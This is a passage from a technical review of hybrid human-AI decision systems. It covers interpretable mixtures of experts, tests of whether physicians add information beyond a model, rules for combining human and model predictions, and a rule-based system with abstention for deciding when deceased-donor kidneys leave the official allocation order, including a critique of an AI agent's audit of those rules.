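The two differ by no more than two points on all datasets except income, wine and sonar. The random forest's low figure for income may reflect a poor setup, since a mixture made only of shallow trees reached 84.9%. Chatterjee and colleagues also used a favourable reporting rule. When one expert handled more than 90% of cases, as on the income and gym data, they trained that expert alone as well and reported the higher of the two accuracies.

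Some of these experts are harder to read than others. A person can follow a tree with two questions, but quadratic discriminant analysis needs a table, for each class, of how every feature varies with every other. The sonar data has 60 features, so each table contains 1,830 different numbers. Quadratic discriminant analysis handled 67% of the sonar cases. The training set had only 156 examples for estimating these tables, which may also help explain the low accuracy.

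The mixture averages its experts' probabilities, so the other experts can overturn a tree's answer even when the tree has a weight of 0.6. Reading the tree alone may therefore not explain the decision. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people find the explanations useful.

A model with readable parts can thus still make decisions that are hard to follow, and a readable gate may be unstable, as the HIV gate's weights showed. Hard routing to a single short rule is easier to follow than a soft average, because that rule is the whole reason for the answer.

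### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Wang and Lin argue that interpretable models often predict less accurately because they have to keep a simple structure, while a black box can use any structure that improves its predictions. They accept that interpretable models sometimes perform equally well, but say that these models more often perform worse on complicated tasks.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against this view in a paper that urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Ferry and colleagues cite it for the view that the general trade-off between accuracy and transparency is a myth. They reply that a hybrid lets people measure the trade-off on a given dataset. Raising the hybrid's transparency from 0% to 100% traces a curve from the black box to a fully readable model, which shows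 how much accuracy drops along the way.

The accuracy lost by making decisions readable varies too much between datasets to support a general rule. On the employment data, up to 70% of decisions became readable without losing accuracy. For the readmission of diabetes patients, none of Wang's hybrids could replace more than 26% of the black boxes' decisions without losing accuracy, although the black boxes were right only 64% of the time. Even when a task is hard for every model, readable rules may therefore be able to replace only a small share of decisions before accuracy falls.

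Such a curve measures the accuracy lost to transparency for only one type of readable model, one set of features and one black box, so it does not refute Rudin. A better scoring system or a more useful feature could later shrink the gap. HybridCORELS reduces this uncertainty when its search finishes, because no other list of the same candidate rules can then score better on the training data, but a readable model of another kind might still be better. A weak black box, by contrast, makes the loss look smaller than it is.

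People choosing a system often learn more by comparing models on particular decisions than by comparing overall accuracy. A black box that is two percentage points more accurate overall may be better only on a small group of difficult cases. A hybrid can then use the black box for those cases and readable rules for the rest. But if the difficult cases also have the most serious consequences, such as those of patients with several diseases, the people who most need an explanation will be the least likely to get one.

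## Medical triage and X-rays: testing whether human judgement adds information

A hybrid of rules and a black box can use only what is in a patient's record, but a doctor who has talked to the patient may know more. Before building a gate that sends cases to the doctor, a hospital can check whether her answers contain information about the outcome that a model could not learn from the record.

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a model's does not show whether her judgement adds information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the outcome is the sum of a recorded feature, a feature that only the expert knows, and noise. The model uses the exact value of the recorded feature. The expert notes only whether each feature is above or below average, and her judgement also varies at random. The model can be much more accurate than she is, even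 though her answers contain information it lacks. The paper therefore tests the hypothesis that, among patients with the same recorded features, the expert's answer is unrelated to the outcome. If the data contradict this, she knows something that no model trained on those features can learn.

### Swapping the answers for matching patients

The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are identical or nearly so.
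2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human answers and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
4. Calculate the fraction of shuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one, deciding each tie by another coin toss. This fraction is, in effect, the p-value.

If the expert's answers add no information to the features, then any difference between the answers for two patients with identical features is due to chance, and the real data should look like any of the shuffled versions. A small p-value means that the expert matched answers to patients better than chance would.

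The smallest test in the study used 100 pairs of identical patients whom physicians had either hospitalised or discharged. In 94 pairs, swapping the two decisions would not change the number of errors, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In five pairs, the physicians had hospitalised the patient who later had an adverse outcome and discharged the one who did not, so a swap would add two errors. In the remaining pair, they had done the reverse, so a swap would remove two errors.

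Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results. The shuffled data have fewer errors than the real data in only one result, where the coin swaps only the last pair. They tie in six results, one with no swaps and five that swap the last pair and one other. Counting each tie as a half gives (1 + 3) / 64 = 0.0625, close to the 0.061 that Alur and colleagues obtained from 1,000 random shuffles.

Every swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed case and one needless admission or removes one of each. The p-value is therefore the same however the two types of error are weighted.

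Pairs that match only roughly make the test less reliable, because physicians may treat the two patients differently due to a recorded difference. This can raise the risk of a false positive by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where L is the number of pairs and ε is the largest amount by which the true chance of a swap differs from one half. With 100 pairs, an ε of just 0.001 can add 9.5 percentage points to that risk. Close matches become rarer as the number of features grows, so the method suits data with few features and would be hard to use on the depression records, which have 1,680.

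### Physicians and the bleeding score

The study covered 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and adds up points for features such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score does not account for whether a patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask about them.

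An adverse outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is hospitalised | Share hospitalised | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
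| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The swap test found strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained extra information, although on the figures above a hospital might replace the physicians with the rule "score above 1". That rule lowers the share of adverse outcomes caught by one percentage point and sends more of the other patients home. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical score inputs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 44, and the physicians had hospitalised the right patient in 42 of these. The p-value was 0.003 with 250 pairs and below 0.001 with 500 or more.

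The test assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes, which is doubtful here. Urgent procedures count only if they happen in hospital, so admission itself could make an adverse outcome more likely to appear in the data. The problem is smaller, though perhaps not absent, because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and the records show when discharged patients return. The result also applies only to the nine inputs to the score. A model that had the patient's medication list might learn some of what the physicians knew.

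A hospital would also want to know which patients benefit from a physician's opinion. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical score inputs. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to judge the physicians group by group. The researchers then formed larger groups by total score. At most score levels, including those just above and below 2, the physicians' decisions still predicted the outcome. This result shows only that physicians add something to this particular score.

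### Groups that algorithms cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a method between these two extremes. The designer first chooses a class of models that the hospital could realistically use, such as all short decision trees. A group of patients is indistinguishable for this class if, within the group, no model's predictions have more than a slight relationship with the outcome. Formally, for every model f in the class,

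|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

where Y is the outcome, α is a small number and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The method divides all patients into such groups. In each group, it then fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the human answer Ŷ alone. For the average squared error within a group, the researchers prove that

error of the regression + 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α

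Suppose that half of the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and that α is zero. The best any model can do is predict 0.5 for everyone, for an error of 0.25. A radiologist correctly classifies 80% of the patients with a collapse and 80% of those without. The covariance between her answers and the outcome is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The regression predicts 0.8 when she reports a collapse and 0.2 when she doesn't, which reduces the error by that amount, to 0.16. If she were right only 20% of the time, the regression would reverse her answers and do equally well. If her answers had no covariance with the outcome, it would give them no weight.

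For a few fixed models, each group is simply the patients who receive the same predictions from all of them. For an unlimited class of models, the researchers train a predictor that no model in the class can improve much within any band of its predictions, and use the bands as groups. In the bleeding study, this method reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups for decision trees up to three questions deep. The physicians' judgement added information that no such tree could provide.

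### Chest X-rays

The X-ray experiment used eight algorithms from a public competition's leaderboard, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The test set had 500 more. Eight radiologists read the test images. The majority vote of five served as the correct answer, and the other three acted as the human experts. For atelectasis, a partial or complete lung collapse, these three did about as well overall as the algorithms.

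The algorithms all predicted a collapse for the same 148 patients, or 29.6% of the sample. Within this group, they could not separate patients with and without a collapse, but the radiologists could to some extent. The three recognised 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without one. The published rates fit a group of 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without, which gives these counts:

| Reader | Right about the 106 with a collapse | Right about the 42 without | Total right |
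|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Human judgement therefore adds information for nearly 30% of patients, but a gate that sent them all to a radiologist would gain at most one correct answer. The information is more useful for adjusting the probability of a collapse. Before anyone reads the image, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapse. The chance rises to 79% if the first radiologist reports a collapse and falls to 49% if she doesn't. If the second radiologist reports no collapse, the chance falls only to 59%, so a collapse is still more likely than not whatever he reports. His answer could still help a hospital decide whom to scan again first.

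The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they found information in the images that the eight algorithms had missed. A better algorithm might learn to use it too. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, because in practice radiologists may also see the patient. But the correct answers came from other radiologists, so any mistakes that radiologists tend to share counted in the experts' favour.

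For two of four other conditions, fluid around the lungs and consolidation, at least two radiologists outperformed the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. Results for the other two conditions looked similar, but there was too little data to be sure.

A second experiment used a much larger class of models. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A predictor built to match any decision tree up to five questions deep was right 72.2% of the time, while the best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time. Even so, the participants' guesses predicted success within every band of the predictor's output. The participants saw the whole photograph, whereas the trees used 33 features extracted from it, such as the number of people and their ages.

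### Asking for input instead of deferring

When a gate defers, it discards the model's prediction. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case where this limits accuracy. A patient has one of four equally common diagnoses, each corresponding to one combination of a laboratory result (positive or negative) and a medical history (positive or negative). The model receives only the laboratory result and the doctor only the history. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. A gate that chooses between them based on the laboratory result cannot raise accuracy above 50%, but a model that receives both the result and the history is always right.

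The 50% limit depends on the doctor guessing at random. If she always chose the diagnosis that goes with a negative laboratory result, a gate could defer every patient with that result and reach 75%, which is still well below what the combined information allows.

Their alternative, learning to ask, trains two models. The standard model f uses the features x. The enriched model g uses x and some human input h, which could be a diagnosis, a statement of confidence or the result of an examination. The gate asks for the input if

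expected loss of f − expected loss of g > τ

Both expectations are conditional on x because the gate must choose before h is available. If the staff can answer questions about at most 20% of patients, τ is the smallest non-negative value that the expected reduction in loss exceeds for no more than 20% of patients. Suppose the loss is the chance of an error, and human input would reduce it by more than 12 percentage points for exactly 20% of patients. Then τ is 12 points. If the input would help only 5% of patients, τ is zero and the gate selects only those patients. Deferral is the special case where g repeats the human's answer.

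Pugnana and colleagues compared asking with deferring on about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three physicians had each checked for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was free of all four. When the human input was a single healthy-or-not answer, asking was no more accurate than deferring, and neither did much better than the simulated physician alone. When the input was the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition, asking was up to about 5% more accurate, with the largest gain when the standard model decided only 10% of cases alone. The physician and model together outperformed either alone only when that share was 5% or less.

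The comparison gives asking an advantage, because the enriched model received the combined opinions of at least three physicians, while deferral used one simulated answer drawn from those opinions. The experiment shows that detailed input is more useful than a yes or no, but a hospital would have to pay several readers to get the input used here.

When the researchers trained the enriched model first, the gate relied on it too much and the standard model learned poorly. Adding a penalty for each question improved accuracy by up to about 16% when the standard model handled 90% of cases. Training the gate and both models together avoided most of the problem.

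### The no-free-lunch theorem

Many hospitals use a simpler arrangement, in which the doctor and the model each state a probability and a fixed formula combines them. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such formula can be safe in all circumstances unless it almost always follows the same party. The theorem makes these assumptions:

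- The outcome is yes or no, and the aim is to make as few errors as possible.
- Each party is calibrated, which means that when it gives a probability of 70%, the outcome occurs 70% of the time.
- The formula is deterministic and uses only the stated probabilities.
- Nobody knows how the parties' probabilities and the outcomes vary together, and the parties need not make their errors independently.

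Under these assumptions, any formula that is never less accurate than the worse party must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. A small example shows how two sensible formulas can fail.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Ill |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Well |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Well |
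| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Ill |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives a 0.9 probability of illness to 30 patients, of whom 27 are ill, and 0.4 to five, of whom two are ill. The same is true of the model. Each is right about 30 of the 35 patients, or 86%. Following whichever is more confident gives the wrong answer whenever they disagree, so only 27 answers are right, or 77%. Averaging the two probabilities does equally badly.

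A hospital with past records of both sets of probabilities and the outcomes would notice that patients are well whenever the doctor and the model disagree. Predicting "well" for those six patients raises accuracy to 94%, higher than either achieves alone. Calibration measures how often the doctor is right when she says 0.9, but not how often she is right when she says 0.9 and the model outputs 0.4.

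The exception for certainty lets two parties cooperate safely if one makes the decisions and the other overrides it only when completely sure. A probability of 0.95 is not enough, because the parties may disagree in exactly the 5% of cases where the overriding party is wrong.

The theorem does not apply to the methods above, mainly because they drop its assumption that nobody knows how the human and the model behave together. Learning to defer trains its gate on cases with both human answers and outcomes, and the gate uses the features of the case as well as the human's and the model's confidence. The regressions on indistinguishable groups need the same kind of data. They also drop the assumption that the human is calibrated, since they can correct or even reverse the human's answers. Learning to ask drops both assumptions too, because it trains the enriched model on features, human input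 and outcomes. The swap test also uses data on human answers and outcomes, but the theorem does not apply to it because it does not combine predictions.

These methods depend on past data, so if the doctors change or the model is updated, the old gate can perform worse than either the doctors or the model alone.

### Combining answers or delegating cases

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examined how well calibration survives when a team combines predictions or delegates cases. One method they studied, by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, multiplies the model's probability for each outcome by how often the human gives this answer when that outcome is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a 0.7 chance of illness. The doctor says "ill" for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and she says "ill"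 now. The combined probability is

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

This is right if the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's prediction once the true state is known. But if she used the same features as the model, and 0.7 was already the best estimate those features allow, the formula counts the same evidence twice and the correct answer is still 0.7.

The researchers tested this on photographs, using labels from people who saw the same images as the model. The best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combination. The researchers also tested skin images with simulated humans. When the simulated human saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, none of which the model saw, the best-calibrated version did produce the best combination.

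They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a combination based on one human answer loses part of the human's knowledge. A doctor who is 90% sure and one who is 60% sure can both say "ill", and the combination treats them alike. This agrees with the X-ray result of Pugnana and colleagues, where detailed input helped and an answer alone did not.

Delegation keeps each party's prediction intact, but the gate can use only the doctor's average accuracy on patients with the same recorded features. Suppose the model is right for about 80% of such patients. The doctor is right for 95% of those who take blood thinners, which only she knows about, and 55% of the rest. If half of them take blood thinners, her average is 75%, so the gate never defers and accuracy stays at 80%. If the gate also had a record of who takes the drug, accuracy would reach 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude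 that combining predictions is a better fit than delegation when the human has a lot of private information. Their results on delegation are theoretical and assume that both parties are calibrated, which is hard to verify in practice.

### What a written rule can add

A written rule that uses only the model's features would always fail the swap test. It gives the same answer for two patients with identical features, so swapping their answers changes nothing, every shuffled dataset ties with the real one, and the p-value is about 0.5. The rule's answer adds no information about the patient beyond the features. Pradier and colleagues' guideline functions are rules of this kind. Combining such a rule with a good model as if it were an independent opinion would cause the double counting described above.

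A rule can still improve predictions if the model cannot make full use of the features. Suppose patients become ill exactly when one of two tests is positive and the other negative, and all four combinations of results are equally common. The predictions of every linear model then have zero covariance with illness, so for linear models all patients form a single indistinguishable group. A rule that compares the two tests predicts illness perfectly. But a two-level decision tree could learn the same pattern, so the rule's benefit disappears once the hospital trains a more flexible model on enough data.

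When data are scarce, a rule can serve as a prior, a starting estimate that the data then correct. Suppose clinical trials suggest that a treatment works for 90% of patients with a rare mutation, and a hospital has treated five such patients, three of them successfully. If the designer gives the trials the weight of 20 patients, the estimate is (18 + 3) / 25 = 84%, rather than the hospital's own 60%. If the hospital had treated 500 patients, 300 of them successfully, the estimate would be 61%, and the prior would hardly matter. The rule adds knowledge that the training data lacked about how the mutation affects treatment in general, but it adds nothing specific to the next patient.

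Neither the swap test nor the covariance check accounts for aims that the outcome label omits, such as preventing drug resistance. Alur and colleagues name fairness, robustness and simplicity as other examples in their X-ray paper. A hospital that wants a rule because it prevents resistance should measure resistance directly and decide how much short-term accuracy to give up.

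## Kidney allocation: readable rules that abstain when uncertain

In the United States, national rules rank the patients who could receive a deceased donor's kidney. The organisation that recovered the kidney offers it to the patients' transplant centres in that order. If its staff expect the kidney to deteriorate before anyone accepts it, they can depart from this order and offer it to a centre that is more likely to use it, which is called out-of-sequence placement. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, describe a system that recommends either following the order or departing from it when the evidence is clear, and refers the remaining cases to a reviewer.

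### The official list and its exceptions

Following the list can leave kidneys unused, while departing from it passes over patients with higher priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted, and AOPO's *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025) reports 9,266 unused kidneys for 2024. *Staying Compliant*, guidance from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), defines out-of-sequence allocation as inconsistent with national policy.

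Staff leave the list at their own discretion, without a standard criterion. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) found that 22.6% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2024 were out of sequence. They studied 4,313 donors with one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from one donor usually have similar quality, and centres had accepted the in-sequence kidney at a median position of 9 on the list. For the other kidney, staff left the list at a median position of 393 in 2020 and 28 in 2024.

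Only 14% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to the centre that had taken the donor's other kidney. The out-of-sequence kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours in cold storage, compared with 19.4 hours for the in-sequence kidneys. Their recipients had spent less time on dialysis (a median of 2.7 years against 4.7) and more often had private insurance. Survival of patients and transplants did not differ significantly. Damage to a single kidney, which the national data don't record, may explain some of these choices, but the study is a reason not to treat staff discretion as a reliable benchmark.

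People therefore exercise judgement in this problem both when they write the list and when they decide to depart from it. The system could use explicit criteria for some of those decisions to depart. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) calls the trigger for departing from the list opaque and subjective, and suggests using machine learning to set it.

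### The price of leaving the list

The models estimate the probability p that a centre will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the list. Staying in sequence has a cost of 1 if nobody accepts the kidney that early. Leaving has a cost of β if somebody would have. The expected costs are

staying: 1 − p

leaving: β · p

Staying is at least as good as leaving if 1 − p ≤ βp. Adding p to both sides gives 1 ≤ (1 + β)p, so the kidney should stay in sequence if

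p ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

Pollack and colleagues mainly use β = 0.5, which gives a threshold of 2/3. A kidney with p = 0.6 then has an expected loss of 0.4 if it stays and 0.3 if it leaves, so it should leave, although a centre would probably accept it early. With β = 2 the threshold is 1/3, and the same kidney should stay.

A designer can express a preference for the official list by raising β, much as a tolerance expresses a preference for the human in learning to defer. A β of 0.5 instead favors departing from the list, because it penalizes an unnecessary departure half as much as a failed early placement. Of the 21,574 kidneys in the test set, 65.5% were accepted early. At this setting, sending every kidney out of sequence therefore scores slightly better than keeping every kidney in sequence, with an average penalty of 0.327 rather than 0.345. The researchers leave to future work the question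 of which β clinicians and procurement staff would choose.

The cut-off at position 100 is a proxy for the risk of discard. About 90% of the kidneys that centres eventually accepted had been accepted by that point. Of the kidneys still unplaced then, 58% were explicitly discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys at the start of the list. But about a fifth of the test kidneys without early acceptance went to a patient later, and the formula gives these the full penalty of 1 too.

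### Acting only when the whole interval agrees

A model's estimate of p may be based on few cases, so the system also calculates a 99% confidence interval. It certifies staying only if the whole interval is above the threshold, and leaving only if the whole interval is below it. With a threshold of 0.667, the system certifies staying if the interval is 0.70 to 0.80. If the interval is 0.60 to 0.72, the model abstains, because leaving would be better if the true rate were 0.60 and staying would be better if it were 0.72.

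Each rule describes a group of kidneys, and its interval comes from kidneys that played no part in learning the rule. If centres accepted a fraction q of n such kidneys early, the interval is

[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 2.576

This is the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. If centres accepted 75 of 100 kidneys early, the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84 and the model abstains. If they accepted 300 of 400, it runs from 0.69 to 0.80 and the model certifies staying.

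The interval describes the group's average rate. A quarter of the kidneys in this group will still not be accepted early, however narrow the interval becomes. With enough data, the system would certify an action for every group whose rate is not exactly at the threshold, and people would have almost nothing left to review, even if individual outcomes were as unpredictable as before.

In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) instead trains a classifier to answer yes, no or "to be decided". Training it requires cases labelled as undecidable, whereas the interval method needs only ordinary outcomes.

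### Combining a tree with a set of rules

The system uses two readable models. The first is a decision tree in which every kidney ends in exactly one leaf, and each leaf has one interval. The second is a set of 80 rules that a program selected from a random forest. If a kidney matches several rules, its interval runs from their lowest lower limit to their highest upper limit, so the model certifies an action only if every matching rule does. If it matches none, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the model abstains.

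A component called the Arbitrator then combines the two results. If both models certify the same action, or if one certifies an action and the other abstains, the Arbitrator recommends that action. If both abstain or they certify opposite actions, the Arbitrator defers the decision to a reviewer.

The next table gives three examples. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) is a clinical score from 0% to 100%, and kidneys with higher scores are likely to stop working sooner. High creatinine in the donor's blood is a sign of poor kidney function.

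| Kidney | Tree's interval | Rule set's interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDPI above 90.5%, with marked scarring and damaged vessels | 0.03–0.07 | 0.02–0.06 | Leave |
| KDPI of 27.5–43.5%, raised creatinine, high sodium | 0.56–0.79 | 0.79–0.88 | Stay |
| KDPI up to 41.5%, lower creatinine, some scarring | 0.49–0.71 | 0–1 (no rule applies) | Defer |

The two models agreed on 98% of the kidneys for which both certified an action. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models, because both were trained on the same records and their intervals were calculated from the same validation kidneys.

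### Accuracy, cost and work for reviewers

The data covered 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, leaving out the years most affected by COVID-19. The researchers used 70% of donors for training, 15% for the intervals and 15% for testing. They compared the readable models with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

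| Method | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| KDPI, fixed cut-off at 85% | 74.4% | 0.245 |
| KDPI, calibrated | 73.9% | 0.180 |
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 0.165 |
| Decision tree | 78.8% | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 80.1% | 0.140 |
| Arbitrator, with XGBoost for deferred kidneys | 80.2% | 0.143 |
| XGBoost | 81.5% | 0.131 |

The calibrated clinical score was 7.6 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, and the tree was 2.7 points less accurate. Accuracy can be misleading here because the two kinds of error carry different penalties. For example, the fixed KDPI cut-off was slightly more accurate than the calibrated score, but its average penalty was about a third higher.

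The Arbitrator's average cost was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost alone. Most of the difference came from kidneys for which only one of the readable models certified an action.

| Certified by | Test kidneys | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of XGBoost | Cost of rules | Cost of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 85.3% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Tree only | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 65.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
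| Rule set only | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 65.3% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 1,393 (6.5%) | – | 70.4% | – | 0.202 |

XGBoost did worse on the 14.2% of kidneys that a single model had certified than on the deferred ones, so the deferred kidneys were not the hardest. The system would handle the 14.2% without a reviewer, but a certified decision can still be a close call. If the early acceptance rate in a large group is 0.60, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.63, the model certifies leaving, and 60% of these departures will turn out to be unnecessary. Leaving has the lower expected loss when β is 0.5, but a clinician might well want to see such cases.

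A stricter version of the system defers every kidney that lacks certification from both models. The reviewer's share rises from 65 to 206 kidneys per 1,000, and the average cost falls from 0.143 to 0.135. However, Pollack and colleagues used XGBoost's decisions in place of a human reviewer's, so the fall in cost shows only that XGBoost beat the rules on the extra cases. By the published figures, the stricter version would be worthwhile only if people kept their average cost on those cases below 0.278. Nobody has measured whether they could, and cases that leave a model uncertain may be hard for people too.

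Reviewers' work would also be spread unevenly across kidneys. Both models certified the same action for 95% of kidneys with a KDPI of 85% or more and 94% of those at 20% or below. For kidneys with a KDPI between 60% and 70%, the system deferred 16% and relied on a single model for another 36.5%. Reviewers would therefore mostly see kidneys of middling quality, and they would have to decide quickly. Making the rules more readable would also take more of reviewers' time. With 7 rules instead of 80, the system deferred 10.8% of kidneys, although the average cost barely changed.

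### What happens to flagged kidneys

The researchers treat discarded kidneys with a KDPI below 85% as good enough to transplant, and the test set included 2,738 of them. The Arbitrator flagged 1,920 of these (70.1%) for out-of-sequence placement, and XGBoost flagged 2,079 (75.9%). Pollack and colleagues project that the Arbitrator would flag 43.9% of all discarded kidneys, or about 3,700 of the 8,418 that went unused in 2023.

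They call these kidneys "potentially saved", but at one point they write that 1,920 to 2,079 patients could have received an organ. The test can't support that claim, because the system recommends leaving the list without identifying which centre should get the kidney, and a centre approached out of sequence can refuse. Some of the kidneys may also have had defects that the records omit.

From July 2019, an earlier national project with a similar aim directed hard-to-place kidneys to centres with a history of accepting them. Li, Tunç and colleagues (2025), in *Improving deceased donor kidney utilization*, report that the project did not increase kidney use, which they blame on a vague definition of "hard-to-place" and a late start. A prediction made before the first offer would address both problems, but only a trial could show whether more patients would receive kidneys.

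Flagging also has a drawback, because the published error rates imply that the Arbitrator would have sent about 2,400 test kidneys out of sequence even though centres had accepted them early. In total, about 37% of the test kidneys would have gone out of sequence. This would be hard to reconcile with current policy, since HRSA is tightening its oversight of such departures. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national system, has a working group on the issue, but its proposals were still conceptual in January, according to a board summary (OPTN, 2026).

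### Learning from past allocation

The labels record what centres accepted under past conditions, which have changed. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. The models use the year as a feature, and some rules apply only to kidneys recovered after 2019. Donors were split at random, so the training and test kidneys came from the same years. A test on later years would better show how long the rules stay valid. The KDPI formula also changed in October 2024, so a rule with a KDPI cut-off of 41.5% may now select different kidneys.

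Some labels are guesses, because the offer records don't show which of a donor's two kidneys a centre accepted. For 23% of donors, the records contain exactly one early acceptance. If both of those donors' kidneys reached a patient, the researchers labelled both as accepted early, but Yu and colleagues' study shows that the second kidney can follow a very different path.

Pollack and colleagues also removed donors whose records contained any of four codes for out-of-sequence placement, which excluded 16,056 kidneys. The kidneys that staff had chosen to expedite are therefore missing, so the study can't compare the system's choices with theirs. The exclusion may be incomplete, because staff sometimes record such placements under a general code, 799, with a free-text explanation. Yu and colleagues found over a million such offers, but Pollack and colleagues did not use this code to exclude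 donors. If staff skipped most of the list for one of these kidneys, its label could reflect their decision instead of the centres' reluctance.

Performance may also drop in procurement organisations that contributed no training data. Li and colleagues' model for predicting which kidneys would go unused had an AUC of 0.90 in ordinary cross-validation. When they trained it without ten of the 58 organisations and tested it on those ten, the AUC averaged 0.83, or 0.86 with biopsy results.

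### Checking the rules against medical research

A clinician can't review 21,574 decisions, but 113 rules are manageable. Pollack and colleagues tried this with a language-model agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6. The agent selected 18 research papers and two official documents, compared the rules with them, and gave each rule one of three verdicts:

- Decide: keep the rule's action for now. It gave this verdict to 62 rules.
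- Defer: ask a physician, because the evidence is mixed or insufficient. This applied to 43 rules.
- Deviate: consider the opposite action, because of newer research or policy. This applied to eight rules.

In all eight "deviate" verdicts, the agent proposed staying in sequence where the rule recommended leaving. Six of them concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden and often reversible loss of kidney function that raises creatinine. One rule covers kidneys with a KDPI of at most 43.5% from donors who had very high creatinine and did not die of oxygen deprivation. Its interval for early acceptance is 0.16 to 0.53, so it recommends leaving. The agent cited studies in which transplanted kidneys with acute injury survived at least as long as those without it.

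Those studies concern how long a kidney works after a transplant, while the rule predicts whether a centre will accept it. If centres keep refusing good kidneys, keeping those kidneys in sequence could make discard more likely. The evidence supports persuading centres to accept them, but it does not show that staying in sequence is better today. The researchers concede for a similar rule that the change would depend on clinicians bringing their practice into line with the research.

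The other two "deviate" verdicts concerned a cut-off for scarring. The studies behind them covered only kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, so they could not validate the cut-off for the better kidneys in question. Missing evidence of this kind seems to call for "defer" under the audit's own definitions.

The procedure had further weaknesses. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize rules that recommended leaving because of high creatinine, so it did not arrive at its focus on acute injury independently. They also encouraged it to be permissive with "decide" and "deviate". The agent chose its own literature and criteria, and used a script to assign most verdicts to groups of similar rules. No clinicians checked the results, and Pollack and colleagues present the audit as a proof of concept.

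If the verdicts were sound, they would add 2,710 kidneys to the 1,393 already deferred, raising the reviewer's share from 6.5% to 19%. Much of the saving in human time therefore depends on how many rules pass the audit.

Readable rules help even when an audit is imperfect. One learned rule applied to donors under 65 centimetres tall, and the researchers suspect that height is a proxy for being under two. A clinician could notice this by reading the rule, but would struggle to find it in an XGBoost model.

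### Compared with a preference for human rules

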